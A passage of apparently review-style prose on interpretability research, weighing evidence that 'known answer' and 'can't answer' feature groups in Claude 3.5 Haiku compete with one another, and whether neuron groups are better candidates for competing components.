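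Supernodes come closest to competing with one another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "known answer" group lowers the activity of the "can't answer" group, and interventions change the output in both directions. This account also helps explain an error that the researchers did not create. Earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, cited by Lindsey and colleagues, offers some support from outside this dictionary. It used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown names that affect whether a model treats a question as answerable.

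The main objection is that the researchers chose these groups by hand, for a few prompts, and had to use unusually high strengths. Finding similar features with another method does not show that it would recover the same groups. The one-way suppression also looks more like a default that can be overridden than a contest between two equal components. On balance, there is good evidence that some groups oppose others through the model's weights, but not yet that these groups are components with their own boundaries.

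Neuron groups avoid the problem of changing dictionaries. The groups that Shilov and colleagues found have already passed tests of acting as a unit, and some of them suppress a particular word. Neuron groups may therefore be a better place than any dictionary to look for competing components, but the tests examined one group at a time and did not pair a suppressing group with the group it opposes.
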